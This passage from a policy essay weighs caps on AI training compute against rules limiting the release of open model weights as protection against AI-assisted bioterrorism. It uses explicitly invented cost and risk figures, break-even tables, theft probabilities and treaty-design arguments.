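Publishing weights moves a state down this table. With the invented figures for DNA screening and safeguards, downstream measures remove about 85 per cent of the harm if models stay closed, but only 43 per cent if open-weight models follow six months behind. If c stays the same, the chance of attack at which a cap breaks even falls from 11.1 to 2.9 per cent, which makes the case for a cap almost four times as strong.

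No terrorist attack has ever done damage on this scale, which is evidence against the higher figures. If the yearly chance had been 8.3 per cent since 1990, the chance of no such attack in the following 36 years would have been only about 4 per cent. At 2.1 per cent, it would have been about 47 per cent. This makes a very high r implausible for the world before capable AI, but it doesn't rule out a yearly chance of one or two per cent, and better models could raise that chance. The record also reflects the controls on materials that were already in place.

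The result depends heavily on K. Cheung and Wang report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025. If a tight cap cost the United States that much each year, the break-even chance at s = 0.2 would rise to 14.6 per cent. A loose cap costing $5 billion would break even at 0.2 per cent if it removed the same share of risk, though it would probably remove less. The value of c would also change before long. If better training methods halved it, every figure in the table would double.

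A state that thinks only of itself should also count only its own share of the damage. If the United States would suffer a quarter of the $10 trillion but pay the full $50 billion, its break-even chance at s = 0.2 would be 8.3 per cent instead of 2.1. A government that also cares about deaths abroad would have a break-even chance between the two. This is a reason for many countries to share the cost of a cap, though each can be expected to offer less than the cap is worth to the world.

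### Trying the cheaper limit first

A cap that passes this test may still not be the best choice. Under the same invented values, with s = 0.2 and r = 3 per cent, $240 billion of expected harm remains each year. Suppose a release rule would remove a quarter of that harm and cost $5 billion.

| Policy | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap alone | $72 billion | $50 billion | $22 billion |
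| Release rule alone | $60 billion | $5 billion | $55 billion |
| Both, if the cap removes 30% of what is left | $114 billion | $55 billion | $59 billion |
| Both, if the cap removes 20% of what is left | $96 billion | $55 billion | $41 billion |

The release rule prevents less harm than the cap but leaves the state $33 billion better off. Adding the cap to the rule brings a further $4 billion at most. The last row is more realistic, because the rule already stops the publication of some of the models that the cap would prevent. In that row, adding the cap makes the state worse off.

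The release rule also breaks even at a much lower risk, when r is only 0.25 per cent. Because no government knows how likely an attack is, each can adopt the rule with more confidence. The same reasoning favours controls on biological data if they turn out to be cheap. A state should add the limits one at a time, starting with the best value, and check at each step whether the next is worth adding to those already in place.

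### When a cap would do better

The example assumes that states can enforce a release rule. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. If dozens of companies in many countries could train the dangerous model, one of them might publish it from somewhere without such a rule, or an employee might publish it anonymously. The rule could then prevent almost none of the harm instead of a quarter of it. A compute cap that covered those countries would stop the model from being trained.

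Theft has the same effect as publication. Suppose ten companies each hold a dangerous closed model, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing the weights to a thief or a leak. The chance of at least one loss within five years is about 64 per cent. With only two such companies it is about 18 per cent. A release rule can't prevent these losses, because it covers only what developers choose to publish. Better security might, but a state that believed adequate security was unachievable would have a reason to prefer that nobody trained the model.

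A cap would also work well if the dangerous ability needed far more computing power than most developers had, and if efficiency improved slowly enough for that gap to last. Inspectors could then monitor a few huge data centres, whereas they could detect very little of the biological data and small research projects.

These conditions tend not to occur together. If only three or four companies can afford to train the model, a government can also supervise their releases and guard their weights. If many can, both release and training are hard to police. The case for a cap is strongest when few organisations can train the model but at least one of them guards its weights poorly, or answers to a government that won't restrict its releases, though that government would still have to accept the cap.

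### Could states that agree on a cap agree on release?

An effective cap would require the United States and China to admit foreign inspectors, declare their data centres and give up their strongest future models. Two governments that trusted each other enough for that could surely agree to keep the few most dangerous models from being published, which is a smaller concession and lets both keep their own models. If they can't manage even that, a cap looks out of reach as well. This removes much of the cap's appeal as a remedy for open weights.

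A compute cap would be easier for states to agree on and enforce than a limit on release. A cap is a number that anyone can compare with a training run's FLOP count. A release rule needs a shared judgment about which models are dangerous, based on tests that can be wrong and that each side may suspect the other of skewing to favor its own companies. Governments have sometimes found it easier, in the same way, to count missiles than to agree on their purpose. An illegal training run may also take months, which gives inspectors some chance of stopping it partway, whereas one mistaken approval puts a model online permanently.

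A compute cap and a release rule would also hurt different countries. Under a cap, the United States would lose its lead. A release rule would hurt China more, because its companies win foreign users by publishing weights. Beijing might therefore prefer a cap, even though a release rule seems milder. Washington would prefer the release rule, so Beijing's preference is little evidence that a cap would be easier to negotiate. China might agree to test models before release if the United States offered something in return, such as giving Chinese hospitals and software defenders access to well-guarded closed models.

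A state that capped training compute would still need a release rule for models below the cap, because some of them would have dangerous abilities as methods improved. But a state can regulate release without limiting compute.

### A cap adopted for other reasons

States might adopt a cap because they fear losing control of AI or want to slow a military race. The benefit against terrorism then only has to bring the total benefit above K. With the invented values, s = 0.2 and a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack, a cap prevents $24 billion of expected harm a year. That alone doesn't justify a cost of $50 billion, but it is nearly half that amount, and a government almost persuaded by other arguments might reasonably change its mind.

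The reason for a cap also affects when it should end. In examining how an agreement to limit training could be relaxed, Finke points out that the parties would have to agree on both the limit and the reason for it. They might be worried about human extinction, military instability, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely resuming development, and parties may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

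A cap meant to prevent loss of control would naturally be lifted once researchers had learned to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Terrorism would still be a problem then, because a perfectly obedient model will help a terrorist as reliably as it helps a doctor unless someone controls who gives it orders. If states lifted the cap and developers published the weights of stronger models, the danger of misuse would arrive all at once.

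Finke also suggests letting a state leave on four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months is too little time to develop and manufacture a vaccine. States that relied on a cap for protection against engineered diseases would need compulsory DNA screening, outbreak detection and a rule on releasing model weights in place before any state gave notice.
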